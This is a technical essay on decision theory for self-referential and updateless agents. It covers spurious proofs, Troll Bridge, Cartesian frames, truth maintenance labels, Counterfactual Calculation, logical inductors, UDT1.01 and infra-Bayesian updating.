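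Benson-Tilsen isn't satisfied with this solution, because the agent deliberately limits what it can know about itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. In a probabilistic version, the agent would take any action it assigned probability zero. It could then avoid conditioning on an impossible event, but in one framework the rule may raise the action's probability only to an infinitesimal.

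A reader of Slepnev's post suggested another repair, in which each agent has a tiny chance of acting at random. No action would then have probability zero, so the agent could ask what tends to happen when it takes each one. Slepnev replied that the copies' random choices would have to be correlated. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, if each copy randomizes independently, one copy's random action is no evidence about what the other does. When the shared program returns "cooperate", a copy that randomly defects usually gets 5, while a copy that cooperates usually gets 3, so defection looks better. Independent randomness therefore removes the spurious proofs, but it also removes the dependence that the agent was supposed to find.

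### Choosing an action and evaluating someone else's

Soares and Fallenstein give a version of the proof search that tries outcomes from best to worst and returns the first action that provably leads to the outcome being tried. In a twin dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the agent first looks for a proof that cooperating or defecting gives 3. There is none, because the twin makes the same move. The agent then looks for a proof that cooperating gives 2, finds one, and cooperates. Nobody has to tell the agent where its twin is in the environment, because the proof establishes this.

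When the procedure evaluates its own action, the order of search protects it against spurious proofs, as in Benson-Tilsen's result. This protection can fail when the procedure evaluates another program's options. Suppose the actions High, Med and Low have utilities 3, 2 and 1, and we use the procedure to find the best action for a program that always returns Low. Peano arithmetic easily proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returned Med, its utility would be 3. If the procedure checks Med before High, it recommends Med.

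Because of this failure, an agent can use the method to choose an action, but not to work out what would have happened if some other program had chosen differently. Soares and Fallenstein suspect that logical implication may be the wrong way to represent such suppositions. Their procedure also needs a halting oracle, which they accept because they want to define a good choice, not provide a practical algorithm. More seriously, the procedure requires proof that an action leads to a particular outcome, so it can't handle chance.

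### Troll Bridge

The diagonal rule prevents an agent from proving that it will not take an action, but the *Troll Bridge* problem shows that a proof-based agent can still reject a good action. The agent can stay put and get 0, or cross a bridge and get 10. If it crosses and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, however, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10. Almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so crossing seems clearly better.

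Let P be the statement "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". Reasoning within Peano arithmetic:

1. Suppose that P is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing gives 10, or at least 0.
3. Either result, combined with P, proves that the agent does not cross. But a proof triggered the crossing, and Peano arithmetic can verify such a proof, so it also proves that the agent crosses.
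4. Peano arithmetic is therefore inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if P is provable, P is true. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.

The agent finds this proof and does not cross. Adding the diagonal rule does not change the result. An agent with the rule might also cross because it had proved that it wouldn't, but that too could happen only if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, in which case the troll would blow up the bridge.

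One might dismiss P as spurious because a conditional is suspect if the easiest way to prove it is to refute its premise. Participants in the discussion of the halting-oracle model had already considered a test of this kind, based on proof length. Slepnev objected that someone could design a formal system in which the wrong proofs were shorter.

*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* argues against a related idea of Scott Garrabrant's, using a problem much like Troll Bridge. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always pays 5. The agent takes action 1 only if it can prove that doing so pays 10. If it did take action 1, Peano arithmetic would prove that it did and that the payoff was 10, and therefore that Peano arithmetic was consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic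 can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent, so the payoff would be 0. This argument can be carried out within Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if A = 1, then U = 0". Yet Peano arithmetic cannot refute the premise A = 1 unless it is inconsistent, so a test that looks for short refutations finds nothing wrong.

People disagree about whether the agent in Troll Bridge is making a mistake. One defense of its caution is that, by its own standards, crossing would show that its reasoning was unsound, but this defense is weak because crossing does not affect whether arithmetic is consistent. It is also unclear how much logical uncertainty would help. An agent that assigned probabilities could cross without having proved anything, which would block step 2, but if a Löbian argument still worked, it would remove the agent's uncertainty.

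The simple method of replacing each call to agent() with a constant does better here. An agent that uses it and trusts arithmetic crosses the bridge, and it also takes the $10 in Benson-Tilsen's universe. It never reasons about its own code, so it can't find a spurious proof, but it also misses agent2() in Newcomb's problem. An agent needs to reason about its own program to find hidden copies of itself, and the same reasoning can lead it to a misleading proof about what it will do.

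### Doing without impossible suppositions

Suppose a robot learns that its source code is program A, and then takes action X. To ask what would have happened if it had taken Y, the robot seems to need the kind of impossible supposition that functional decision theory requires. Two proposals are meant to avoid that supposition.

One proposal is that there is no fact about what would have happened if the robot had acted differently. Before acting, the robot does not know what it will do, so it can compare the conditionals "if I take X, then …" and "if I take Y, then …" as statements about the actual world. Proof search works this way, and the proposal explains how a deterministic agent can deliberate. But it is subject to both the five-and-ten problem and Troll Bridge. It also makes choices hard to criticize, because anyone who knows what the robot did can prove anything about the alternative.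 The robot also refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because it considers the world as it has observed it.

The other proposal makes source code depend on policy. If the robot had taken Y, its policy would have been different, so its code would have been some other program B, and it would have read B when it looked. This supposition is consistent. The proposal also blocks the argument in the five-and-ten problem without the diagonal rule. A proof that program A takes $5 doesn't establish what an agent that takes $10 would get, because that agent would not be running A.

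Yudkowsky and Soares rejected supposing that the agent has a different decision function, because the predictor had modeled the actual one. In this proposal, the supposition also changes earlier events. If the robot had run B, its programmers would have written B, and a predictor who read the code would have read B. This preserves the link to the prediction, but it treats much of the past as dependent on the choice. The proposal therefore resembles evidential reasoning and may give similar answers in cases like the smoking lesion.

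It must also specify which program B would be. Suppose that going left has paid 10 in each of 100 rounds and the agent believes that going right pays 5. To evaluate going right on the next round, the agent has to imagine a program that goes right after such a history. Worlds that contain such a program may be unusual in other ways. If going right pays 100 in a tenth of them and 5 in the rest, it appears to be worth 14.5, so the agent stops going left even though it has good reason to think left is better. A defender can reply that if a program goes right, the most likely explanation is that it does not maximize its payoff, not that going right pays well. That may be true, but the agent then needs a rule for imagining a change to its code without also changing the payoffs.

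The obvious rule is to make B identical to A except for the action in question. This keeps the rest of the world nearly the same, but it makes B act on an arbitrary exception in its code. A troll that punishes agents for crossing without a good reason could therefore blow up the bridge when B crosses.

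## How can one record which states of knowledge rest on which observations?

An agent that knows which other decisions depend on its own must still work out what knowledge it can use when it chooses. If it draws a conclusion from a private observation, it can't expect a copy elsewhere to draw the same one, as in the spaceship example. A commenter in the 2009 discussions therefore wanted a single structure to hold many partly dependent states of knowledge. The agent could then use this structure to extract decisions unaffected by knowledge that does not belong to them.

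A full table of the agent's policy, with a row for each possible sequence of observations, meets this requirement in principle, because a private observation affects only the rows that contain it. But the table doubles in size with every extra bit observed, so an agent that observes 20 bits needs 1,048,576 rows. The commenter contrasted this with probabilistic graphs, which are useful because they compress a large probability distribution to a manageable size.

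Compression is possible when each decision rests on only a few observations. If the agent makes ten decisions and each rests on just two of the 20 bits, it needs four rows per decision, or 40 in total. But it can compress this much only if it knows which two bits each decision rests on.

### Splitting up the input

A commenter in a later discussion suggested dividing X, the agent's input in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, into two parts, X₁ and X₂. X₁ is the same for every instance of the agent whose decision is at stake, while X₂ can differ between instances. The agent can then update on X₁ in the ordinary way and choose a policy that assigns an action to each possible X₂.

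The commenter also showed that an agent can go wrong by using an observation in its payoffs but not in its probabilities. An urn contains either 90% red balls and 10% blue ones or the reverse, with equal probability. Someone draws a red ball and puts it back. The next draw is worth 1 if its color matches the first and −2 if it doesn't. If the agent uses the first draw to set the payoffs at 1 for red and −2 for blue, but doesn't update its probabilities for the urn's contents, it values the next draw at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5. The correct value is 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46. The agent gets this value whether it updates on the red ball or treats the first color as unknown throughout.

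To divide its knowledge correctly, an agent needs to know the support of each conclusion, which is the set of observations it used to compute that conclusion. We can write a state of knowledge as a program whose parameters are the observations in its support. Suppose two copies of an agent, East and West, both read a public bit h. East also reads a private bit g, and West reads a private bit k. If East computes one conclusion as f₁(h) and another as f₂(h, g), West can reproduce the first but not the second. The agents can coordinate their decisions only on what they compute from observations they both have.

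A computation may read observations that don't affect its result. If East reads g and computes g − g, the result is 0 whatever g is, and West can get the same result without reading anything. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021) gives a definition that excludes such inputs. It describes each possible world by the values of several separate factors, and defines the "history" of a variable as the smallest set of factors that determines its value. It also proves that the histories of two variables share no factors exactly when the variables are independent under every probability distribution that treats the factors as independent.

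The paper is about inferring the order of events in time, so using histories to measure support is a new application. By the theorem, reports with separate histories are independent, but overlapping histories only make dependence possible. Suppose East reports whether h and g differ, and West reports whether h and k differ. Their histories, {h, g} and {h, k}, overlap. If all three bits are fair, the reports are still independent and agree with probability 0.5. If h is fair but g and k are each 1 only 10% of the time, the reports are dependent and agree with probability 0.82.

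### Information partitions

The standard way to record what a player knows in game theory is to list the possible worlds and group together those the player can't tell apart. These groups are the cells of a partition. In a game with several moves, the corresponding groups of decision points are called "information sets". The player must choose the same action everywhere in an information set, because nothing the player has observed distinguishes its points. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) similarly says that the effects of a planning agent's action can depend on any feature of the world, but the agent's choice of action can depend only on what it observes and remembers. An agent with no sensors has a single cell and carries out a fixed sequence of actions.

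The example with East and West has eight possible worlds, one for each combination of h, g and k. East can't see k, so its partition has four cells of two worlds each. West can't see g, so its partition also has four cells, but they pair the worlds differently. To find what the two have in common, we merge cells until every remaining group is a union of East's cells and also a union of West's. This leaves two groups of four worlds, one for each value of h. Aumann used this construction in 1976 to define common knowledge. It also identifies the observations on which copies of one program can coordinate, though this goes beyond Aumann's use of it.

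The method works even if the copies describe their observations differently. Suppose the two private letters always contain the same bit. Then only four worlds are possible, and both copies can tell them all apart. The partitions therefore show that g is shared, even though each copy thinks of its letter as private.

Partitions do not show every kind of dependence. In Aumann's device for the game of Chicken, one player has the cells {A} and {B, C}, and the other has {A, B} and {C}. Merging the cells that overlap leaves a single group, so the players have no informative observation in common, yet their actions are dependent. To predict the other player, an agent also needs the probabilities of A, B and C.

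### Observable events in Cartesian frames

Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, defines observation by what an agent can do with it. A Cartesian frame is a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each possible state of the environment. The entry for option a and state e is the resulting possible world, written a · e. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, a forum post, compares much of the project to recovering the order of moves and the players' information from a table of strategies and results.

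Let E be an event, meaning a set of possible worlds. The agent can observe E if, for every pair of options a₀ and a₁, it has an option a that satisfies two conditions in every state of the environment e:

- if a · e is in E, then a · e = a₀ · e
- if a · e is not in E, then a · e = a₁ · e

An agent can observe an event E if it can combine any two of its options according to whether E happens. Garrabrant's example is an agent that may carry an umbrella. If its only options are "always carry" and "never carry", it can't observe rain, because neither option has it carry the umbrella in rain but not in sunshine. If it sees the weather before it leaves, it also has the options "carry only in rain" and "carry only in sunshine". It can then combine any two options, so rain is observable.

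An agent can use this definition to tell when it is safe to update, although Garrabrant does not offer it for that purpose. Suppose one option is best in rain and another in sunshine. If rain is observable, the agent also has an option that gives the best result in both, so an agent that waits, updates on the weather and then chooses does as well as one that chose the best policy in advance. This assumes the agent's choice does not affect the probability of each state of the environment.

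Updating also saves work. Garrabrant shows that the frame for an agent that sees the weather is the product of two smaller frames, one for rain and one for sunshine, so the agent can treat them as separate problems. An agent that observes four bits and chooses between two acts has 65,536 policies. If all the bits are observable in this sense, the problem splits into 16 separate choices, and the agent only has to make the one for the bits it sees.

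The frame for counterfactual mugging is different:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay if asked** | lose $100 | win $10,000 |
| **Refuse if asked** | lose nothing | win nothing |

For heads to be observable, the agent would need an option that gives the result of paying on heads and the result of refusing on tails, which means losing $100 on heads and winning nothing on tails. No row has those entries, so heads is not observable, even though the agent sees the coin. If Omega paid nothing on tails whatever the agent chose, the row for paying would have those entries and heads would be observable. The test therefore shows whether the agent's choice on heads also matters on tails. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* defines observation in its own framework, and the agent in counterfactual mugging fails that test too.

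The game of Chicken between copies gives a similar result. Suppose we try to combine "always yield" if one copy receives the recommendation "dare" with "always dare" if it doesn't. When that copy receives "dare", its twin receives "yield", and both must yield, so the policy must yield on either recommendation. But when both copies receive "yield", both must dare. No policy can both yield and dare in response to "yield", so the recommendation is not observable and updating on it is risky.

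Parfit's hitchhiker shows why an agent can't observe what it controls. If the driver never makes a mistake, the frame has a single column, in which paying leads to town and refusing leads to death in the desert. The agent can ensure either that it reaches town or that it doesn't, so reaching town is controllable. Garrabrant proves that no event is both controllable and observable, as long as the frame has at least one column. The proof relies on the fact that if an event is observable, the worlds in each column are either all inside it or all outside it. If the driver is sometimes wrong, the agent can no longer ensure that it reaches town. But every column still contains one world in which it does and one in which it doesn't, so "in town" is still not observable.

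"Observable" is a technical term here. In another of Garrabrant's examples, a meteor may strike before the agent is born, and the agent counts as observing the strike because all its options have the same result if the meteor hits. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* adds that an agent with only one option observes everything, and an agent with full control over the outcome observes nothing beyond what is certain or impossible. Giving an agent another option can make an event unobservable. If the umbrella carrier could make it rain by seeding the clouds, rain would depend on its choice, and it could no longer base its options on the weather in the required way.

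### Labels for conclusions

Johan de Kleer's assumption-based truth maintenance system, published in 1986, records how an agent reached a particular conclusion. Partitions and frames describe what the agent could do with its information, but they don't record this. In de Kleer's system, each conclusion has a label listing the minimal sets of assumptions from which it follows. A set is minimal if the conclusion no longer follows when we remove any member. De Kleer designed the system so that problem-solving programs could explore several hypotheses at once. He was not concerned with copies or predictors, but we can treat observations as his assumptions.

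Suppose East and West are traveling separately to the same town and want to use the same means of transport. They have the following information:

- R: the radio warns of a storm. Both copies hear it.
- B: East's barometer falls. Only East sees it.
- T: the timetable shows that trains are running. Both copies read it.

Either R or B is enough to conclude that the ferry will not sail, so the label of that conclusion is {R}, {B}. If the ferry will not sail and trains are running, the agent should take the train. To label this conclusion, we take the union of one set from each premise's label, for every possible choice of sets. The result is {R, T}, {B, T}. We delete any set that contains another.

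Even if East looked at the barometer first and chose the train because of it, East can still count on West to take the train, because West has both R and T. If the radio had been silent, East could have relied only on {B, T} and would have had no reason to think West would reach the same conclusion. The label must therefore list every minimal set of observations that supports the conclusion, not just the set East used. To predict what West can conclude, East looks for labels with at least one set that contains only observations West has.

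The system also lists combinations of assumptions that lead to a contradiction, which de Kleer called "nogoods", and removes from every label any set that includes one. An agent can use this to store conclusions from incompatible branches, such as "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails", in a single structure, as long as no conclusion requires both. This is close to what the 2009 commenter asked for. In counterfactual mugging, "Omega asks for $100" would have the label {heads} and "Omega pays if I would have paid" would have the label {tails}. The agent could then reason about either branch without deleting the other.

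Labels record whether a conclusion follows, but not how probable it is, so the agent has to store probabilities separately. They also don't record whether a choice in one branch affects the result in another. The agent would have to find that link by one of the methods in earlier sections and add it as a further conclusion.

### Moves that depend on part of the history

The 2009 commenter remarked in passing that the state network is related to game semantics, a branch of logic that treats a proof or program as a strategy in a dialogue where one player defends a claim and the other challenges it. In several versions, a player's move may depend only on their "view", the part of the earlier dialogue that bears on the current challenge. Coquand (2026), in *Two Remarks about Game Semantics of Classical Logic*, reports the logician Stefano Berardi's suggestion for extending the notion of views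 and debates.

A related idea appears in independence-friendly logic, which Jaakko Hintikka helped to develop. In a world with two objects, the statement "for every x there is a y equal to x" can be treated as a game in which one player picks x, then the other picks y and wins if y equals x. If the second player sees x, they can always win by picking the same object. If they must choose y without knowing x, no strategy guarantees a win. The two games differ only in whether the second move may depend on the first.

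The commenter did not explain the connection, but a view seems to play the same role as a support. A strategy that uses only the view returns the same answer when other parts of the history change, just as West's conclusion from R and T does not change with East's barometer. Game semantics thus gives a precise way to say that a decision ignores certain knowledge. But the rules of the game determine each player's view, whereas an agent in a decision problem must work out which of its observations another instance shares.

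### Counterfactual Calculation

In 2011, Nesov described a thought experiment called Counterfactual Calculation, in which an agent can easily use a conclusion outside the state of knowledge it belongs to. The agent must write on a test sheet whether the value of a formula Q is even or odd. At first it considers both equally likely, then it types Q into a calculator that is right 99% of the time. The calculator shows "even".

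Omega now appears and asks the agent to consider the counterfactual world in which the calculator showed "odd" for the same formula. The agent decides what answer Omega will write on the test sheet in that world. The agent is 99% sure that Q is even, and the value of a formula can't differ between worlds. So it seems that the calculator in the other world must have malfunctioned, and that Omega should write "even" there.

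An updateless agent instead starts from the probabilities it had before it used the calculator:

| | Q is even | Q is odd |
|---|---|---|
| **Calculator shows "even"** | 0.495 | 0.005 |
| **Calculator shows "odd"** | 0.005 | 0.495 |

This sheet exists only if the calculator shows "odd", so only the second row matters. Writing "odd" on it is correct with probability 0.495, and writing "even" with probability 0.005. The agent should therefore tell Omega to write "odd", while writing "even" on its own sheet. A policy of copying the display onto each sheet is right 99% of the time, compared with only 50% for writing "even" on both.

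The mistake in the first argument was using the 99% probability that Q is even to choose an answer for the other sheet. That probability rests on the first row's observation that the calculator shows "even". The agent in the second row has not made this observation.

One objection is that the agent is deliberately giving an answer it believes is wrong, since by its current beliefs "odd" has only a 1% chance of being correct on any sheet. An updateless agent can accept this and reply that its policy also has to do well if Q is odd, as it would have said before it looked at the calculator. The same disagreement arises in counterfactual mugging, and anyone who refuses to pay there has the same reason to write "even" here.

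A variant in the discussion makes the updateless answer even harder to accept. In the actual world, the agent uses a method that is wrong once in a trillion times and finds that Q is even. In the counterfactual world, it has only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, which shows "odd". Before any observation, the probability that Q is odd and the old calculator shows "odd" was 0.45, and the probability that Q is even and it shows "odd" was 0.05. The updateless agent therefore still has Omega write "odd" in the counterfactual world, which would be right nine times out of ten. The better method makes no difference, because its result is not available in the world where the old calculator showed "odd".

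### Is the counterfactual underspecified?

Many readers replied that the question has no answer until we know how Omega chose the counterfactual world. If Omega always describes a world with the opposite display, the agent learns nothing about Q and remains 99% sure that Q is even. But suppose Omega has an independent calculator of the same quality and reports whatever it shows. A report of "odd" is then 99 times as likely if Q is odd as if Q is even. This cancels the evidence from the agent's own calculator, so the agent's probability that Q is even falls to 50%.

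Statisticians know this problem from ordinary observations. *Updating Probabilities* describes a process in which one possible world is actual and a mechanism selects which true event to reveal to the agent. The agent can simply condition on the revealed event only if the mechanism was equally likely to reveal it in every world where the event is true. Otherwise the agent also has to consider why it received this information rather than something else.

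An updateless agent can avoid part of the objection because it evaluates its instruction to Omega with the probabilities it had at the start, so it doesn't need to know how confident it should be in Q after hearing the description. But it still needs to know where the instruction will take effect. One reader asked at what point the counterfactual world diverges from the actual one. If Omega merely changes the display after the calculator has found "even", the agent should say "even", because the calculator's original result is part of that world's history too. The four probabilities above apply only if the calculator showed "odd" in the ordinary way.

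Another participant described a version with many worlds that all have the same Q, where Omega visits one at random and copies its calculator's result onto the sheets of all worlds with a different display. If Q is even, 99% of the displays are right, so Omega has a 99% chance of making every sheet correct and a 1% chance of making them all wrong. On average, 99% of the sheets are correct, the same as when each world follows its own display, although a risk-averse agent might prefer the certainty of a few wrong sheets. If Omega instead visits only worlds where the calculator shows "even", copying that answer makes every sheet correct when Q is even and wrong when Q is odd, for an average of 50%.

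The objection is right that the value of an instruction depends on Omega's rule for choosing worlds. But the original argument for "even" still fails, because it also left out that rule. On the intended reading, Omega appears only where the calculator shows "even", and the answer for the other sheet is "odd".

### What each method records and costs

The methods record different things, and none of them fully meets the requirement of 2009:

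| Method | What it records | Cost | Mathematical conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full policy table | The action for every sequence of observations | 2ⁿ rows for n bits | Does not record them |
| Information partition | Which worlds the agent can tell apart | Up to 2ⁿ worlds for n bits | Treats the agent as knowing all of them |
| Observable events | Which events the agent can safely base its choice on | A check of every pair of options | Treats the agent as knowing all of them |
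| Truth maintenance labels | The minimal assumptions behind each conclusion | Depends on the inferences made, and exponential at worst | Records those the agent has derived |

The test for observable events takes the most computation to carry out directly. With four bits and two acts, there are more than four billion ordered pairs of options to check, so the test is more useful as a definition of safe updating than as a procedure. Labels are often short, but they can also grow quickly. A conclusion that depends on 20 assumptions may have as many as 184,756 minimal sets in its label.

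An agent can also save effort by not working out every branch. A later forum comment describes an agent that draws many conclusions from its actual observation and few from the alternatives, which it leaves to its counterfactual versions. It keeps the other branches, so it can return to them. But it doesn't know in detail what its other versions would conclude, so it is less able to coordinate with them. This seems a reasonable compromise when the branches have little effect on each other, but a bad one in counterfactual mugging.

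Partitions and frames both have difficulty representing mathematical conclusions. A partition lists possible worlds, and Q has the same value in all of them, so the agent it describes already knows whether Q is even. To represent the agent's uncertainty, we have to include worlds in which Q has the wrong value, as the table for Counterfactual Calculation does. In a Cartesian frame, what an agent observes includes everything that follows logically from its observations. A second paper titled *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) treats two frames as equivalent if they differ only in duplicate rows or columns. Two policies that always have the same results therefore count as one option, even if the agent reaches its decisions by different reasoning.

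A truth maintenance system does better, because it contains only the conclusions that the agent has derived. But if the agent proves something without using any observation, the conclusion's label contains only the empty set, so the conclusion holds in every branch. Suppose the agent in Counterfactual Calculation had worked out by hand that Q is even. Because the support would be empty, this result would also apply to the world with the old calculator, and the agent would tell Omega to write "even" there. To get the updateless answer, the agent would have to list its own calculation among the observations that support the result.

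## What happens when thinking itself counts as an observation?

An agent that counts its own calculations as observations can decide without using their results. It sometimes has good reason to, because working out an answer can destroy a dependence that would have benefited the agent.

### Simulating the other player

In the 2009 discussion, Dai described a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in which a leader moves first and a follower sees that move before replying. Their decision procedures are similar but not identical. The payoffs are the same as before, so each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

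A follower that updates on the leader's move can infer nothing more about that move from its own choice, so it defects. An updateless follower evaluates its reply as though it had not seen the move, so the two decisions remain dependent and it can cooperate. But a follower with enough computing power to run the leader's program to the end can learn the move by calculation. Dai's theory keeps observations out of the follower's probabilities, but those probabilities come from the "mathematical intuition" subroutine, and the theory doesn't prevent that subroutine from running the leader's program. Once it has, the leader's move is certain whatever the follower does, and defecting gives the follower a higher payoff. The leader expects this and defects too, so each gets 1.

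One participant asked how the leader could expect the follower to defect if it lacks the power to simulate the follower. A general argument seems to be enough, since a player that can calculate the leader's move will treat it as settled and therefore defect. Another participant objected that exact simulation is a crude method and asked why the follower would provoke mutual defection. Dai replied that the follower has no choice in his formulation, because the agent does not optimize how its subroutine works. Banning simulation would not help either, since simulating the opponent is clearly right in a game like rock-paper-scissors. Dai added the case to his list of unsolved problems.

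A version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor" has the same structure. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It runs the predictor's program, learns what the prediction is, and takes both boxes because that adds $1,000 either way. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this short argument, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent ends up with $1,000, while a less powerful agent that took only the opaque box would have had $1,000,000.

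In Dai's game, the follower would do better with a policy of copying the leader's move. If the leader can foresee this policy, each player gets 3. To choose this policy, the follower has to treat the result of its simulation like a move it sees. The policy can respond to that result, but the follower must not use it to decide which policy is best.

### The mathematical coin

Counterfactual mugging raises the same difficulty when a digit of pi replaces the coin. In this version, Omega asks for $100 if the trillionth digit is even, and if it is odd, Omega pays $10,000 to an agent it predicts would have handed over the $100. An agent that has worked out that the digit is even sees only a loss in paying. It could use its probabilities from before the flip if Omega had used a coin, but it is unclear which probabilities to use for a digit, because a coherent probability distribution gives the true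 parity a probability of 1 from the start.

*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs*, a forum post, considers what an agent should do if Omega uses the third digit of pi, which is 4. Paying seems foolish because everyone knows that digit, but then there has to be a point between the third digit and the trillionth where paying starts to make sense. Someone who has memorized six digits would want their later self to keep paying on the digits they have yet to learn, because otherwise they would do worse at this game as they got better at mathematics.

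A reader objected that the difficulty of the calculation is irrelevant, and that the agent should ask whether Omega had worked out the digit before making the offer. Omega's knowledge does matter, because an agent that pays gains $4,950 on average if Omega picks digits without looking, but loses $100 every time if Omega looks first and uses only even digits. It is also hard to believe that Omega didn't know the third digit. But an agent that fully trusts that Omega hadn't worked out the trillionth digit still needs a probability from before it did the calculation.

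### Returning to an early state of belief

Logical inductors can supply such a probability. *Logical Induction* describes their beliefs as prices in a market. Each day, the algorithm sets prices between 0 and 1 for various mathematical statements, and simulated traders bet on which are true. The algorithm has to set the prices so that no trader with an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a finite amount. If the market kept pricing claims that distant digits of pi are 7s at 0.3, a trader could profit by selling them repeatedly. If no efficient method can predict these digits, the price has to settle near 0.1.

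An agent could save the state of its inductor on some early day, use it to rank policies, and then follow the best one regardless of what it works out later. If the saved state gives the trillionth digit an even chance of being odd, the agent pays Omega. The follower in Dai's game also cooperates, as long as the saved state reflects the link between the two programs but not the leader's actual move. *Universal Inductors* defines an inductor whose state on each day is a full probability distribution over infinite bit strings. The paper was part of an early plan for a "logically updateless" version of Dai's theory.

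The drawback is that the agent has to rely on poor beliefs. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything, because it hasn't had time to make them coherent. Suppose the saved state gives "odd" a probability of p. Paying is better when $10,000p exceeds $100(1 − p), or when p is above 1/101, about 1%. If p happened to be 0.5%, the agent would refuse. A later state may already contain the answer, which is the problem noted earlier for graphs.

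### Plannable and unplanned observations

Even an agent with a good early state must do some thinking to choose a policy, and it can't plan for everything this thinking turns up. In *UDT1.01*, a sequence of forum posts that includes the one on implicit beliefs, Diffractor (2024) tries to design an updateless procedure that accounts for this. An observation is "plannable" if the agent can decide in advance how to react to it, and "unplanned" if it can't or didn't.

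An agent can usually plan for news from outside, because a policy can assign an action to each possible message. But to choose between policies, the agent needs to know things like how useful it is to make a sandwich when it isn't hungry, or how its conduct in wartime affects the chance of war. It calculates these numbers, and it would act differently if they came out differently. They are therefore observations too, but the policy doesn't assign actions to them.

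An agent's beliefs about dependence are unplanned observations of this kind. Whether to pay Omega depends on how much Omega's behavior varies with the agent's choice, which the agent has to calculate. It could add an entry to its policy for every possible result of this calculation. But to fill in those entries, it would need to know how acting on one result affects the branches where the calculation came out differently. That requires further calculation, whose results are also unplanned observations.

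Diffractor represents this with two trees. The contracted tree has a node for each sequence of outside observations. The expanded tree also records the agent's belief state at each point. After ten binary observations, the contracted tree has 1,024 histories. If just eight belief states could follow each observation, the expanded tree would have 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Each node in the contracted tree therefore stands for many nodes in the expanded one, so an earlier self that plans with the contracted tree is uncertain what its later self will do, even if the later self follows a fixed procedure.

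UDT1.01 is a procedure for choosing how to act at a node of the contracted tree, given the agent's beliefs on reaching it. Diffractor derived it by asking which small change in the agent's behavior at that node would help most. Under certain assumptions, mixing a little UDT1.01 into that behavior is at least as good as mixing in the same amount of any other procedure.

This guarantee covers only small changes at one node, so the agent can still get stuck. Take the earlier game in which an agent receives $10 or $20 only if its answers on heads and tails match. If it starts from "$10 either way" and shifts to $20 with 1% probability on heads alone, its expected payoff falls from $10 to $9.90. It has to change both answers to do better.

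### Whose beliefs should the agent use?

If the agent's earlier and later selves agreed on how its actions affected each branch, they could make one plan. But when each self has to work out those effects, selves that have learned different things may work against each other.

In most cases the later self should decide, because it knows more. An agent that can win $10 by guessing a bit expects $5 if it guesses now and $10 if it first works out the bit. In general, for an action y and an unknown x that does not depend on the agent's plan:

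max over y of E[f(x, y)] ≤ E[max over y of f(x, y)]

The left side is the value of choosing now, and the right side is the value of choosing after learning x. Waiting can be a mistake when another agent reacts to commitments made now but isn't clever enough to foresee what the later self will do. For example, a weak leader in Dai's game might be able to read a public promise to cooperate but not follow a long calculation that leads to cooperation.

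When fully written out, UDT1.01 adds up four kinds of term:

| Term | What it measures | Whose beliefs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Effects on what happens next | The agent's present beliefs |
| Retrocausal | Effects on whether the agent reaches its present situation | Those of the past self whose prospects the decision affects |
| Acausal | Effects on other branches | Those of the latest self that didn't know which branch would occur |
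| Corrective | Mistakes an earlier self expected because its later self would overlook the special force of early commitments | Those of the earlier self |

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent in town knows that paying costs $1,000. The agent in the desert believed that a policy of paying would raise its chance of rescue from 1% to 99%, an increase worth $980,000. UDT1.01 uses the desert self's estimate of this effect, so the agent pays.

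Diffractor chooses the most recent past self that could still commit and had not yet seen the effects of the decision. A self in another branch can't bind the agent, and there may be no fact about what the agent would have believed if the digits of pi had been different. The beliefs of future selves aren't available yet. A more recent past self already knows how things turned out and no longer cares about the alternatives. A more distant one would rather leave the commitment to a better-informed successor.

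For a digit of pi, the agent should therefore use the beliefs it had just before it learned the digit. This at least gives the agent a way to decide how far back to go, and it may explain why the agent shouldn't pay on the third digit. Someone who learned that digit as a child may not have been able to consider and make such a commitment beforehand.

The procedure adds the terms together, so a past self's wishes are not absolute. If the causal effects turn out to be much larger than that self expected, they can outweigh the other terms. For example, a promise made when one life was at stake need not be kept if keeping it would destroy the world.

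### An update that keeps the other branches

Diffractor modeled this procedure on the update rule in infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose world is too complicated to match any of their hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Vanessa Kosoy, who developed the theory, said it basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and similar cases.

An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possible environments and ranks each policy by its expected utility in the worst of them. Each environment responds only to what the agent actually does, and not to what it would have done in other situations. To represent counterfactual mugging, we therefore use one environment for each prediction Omega might have made. The expected payoffs in dollars are:

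| | Omega predicted payment | Omega predicted refusal |
|---|---|---|
| **Pay on heads** | 4,950 | −50 |
| **Refuse on heads** | 5,000 | 0 |

Refusing has the better worst case, since the lowest number in its row is 0 and the lowest in the row for paying is −50. But the −50 and the 5,000 come from false predictions, which a reliable Omega doesn't make. Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel exclude such cases with a device they call Nirvana. If the agent ever contradicts the prediction built into an environment, that environment gives it an unlimited reward, so a false prediction can never be the worst case. Paying then scores 4,950 and refusing scores 0, so the agent pays.

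After an observation, the agent updates each environment but also keeps two numbers. One is λ, the probability of reaching the present situation. The other is b, the part of the expected utility that comes from not reaching it. The agent then scores a policy in that environment as:

λ × (expected utility from here on) + b

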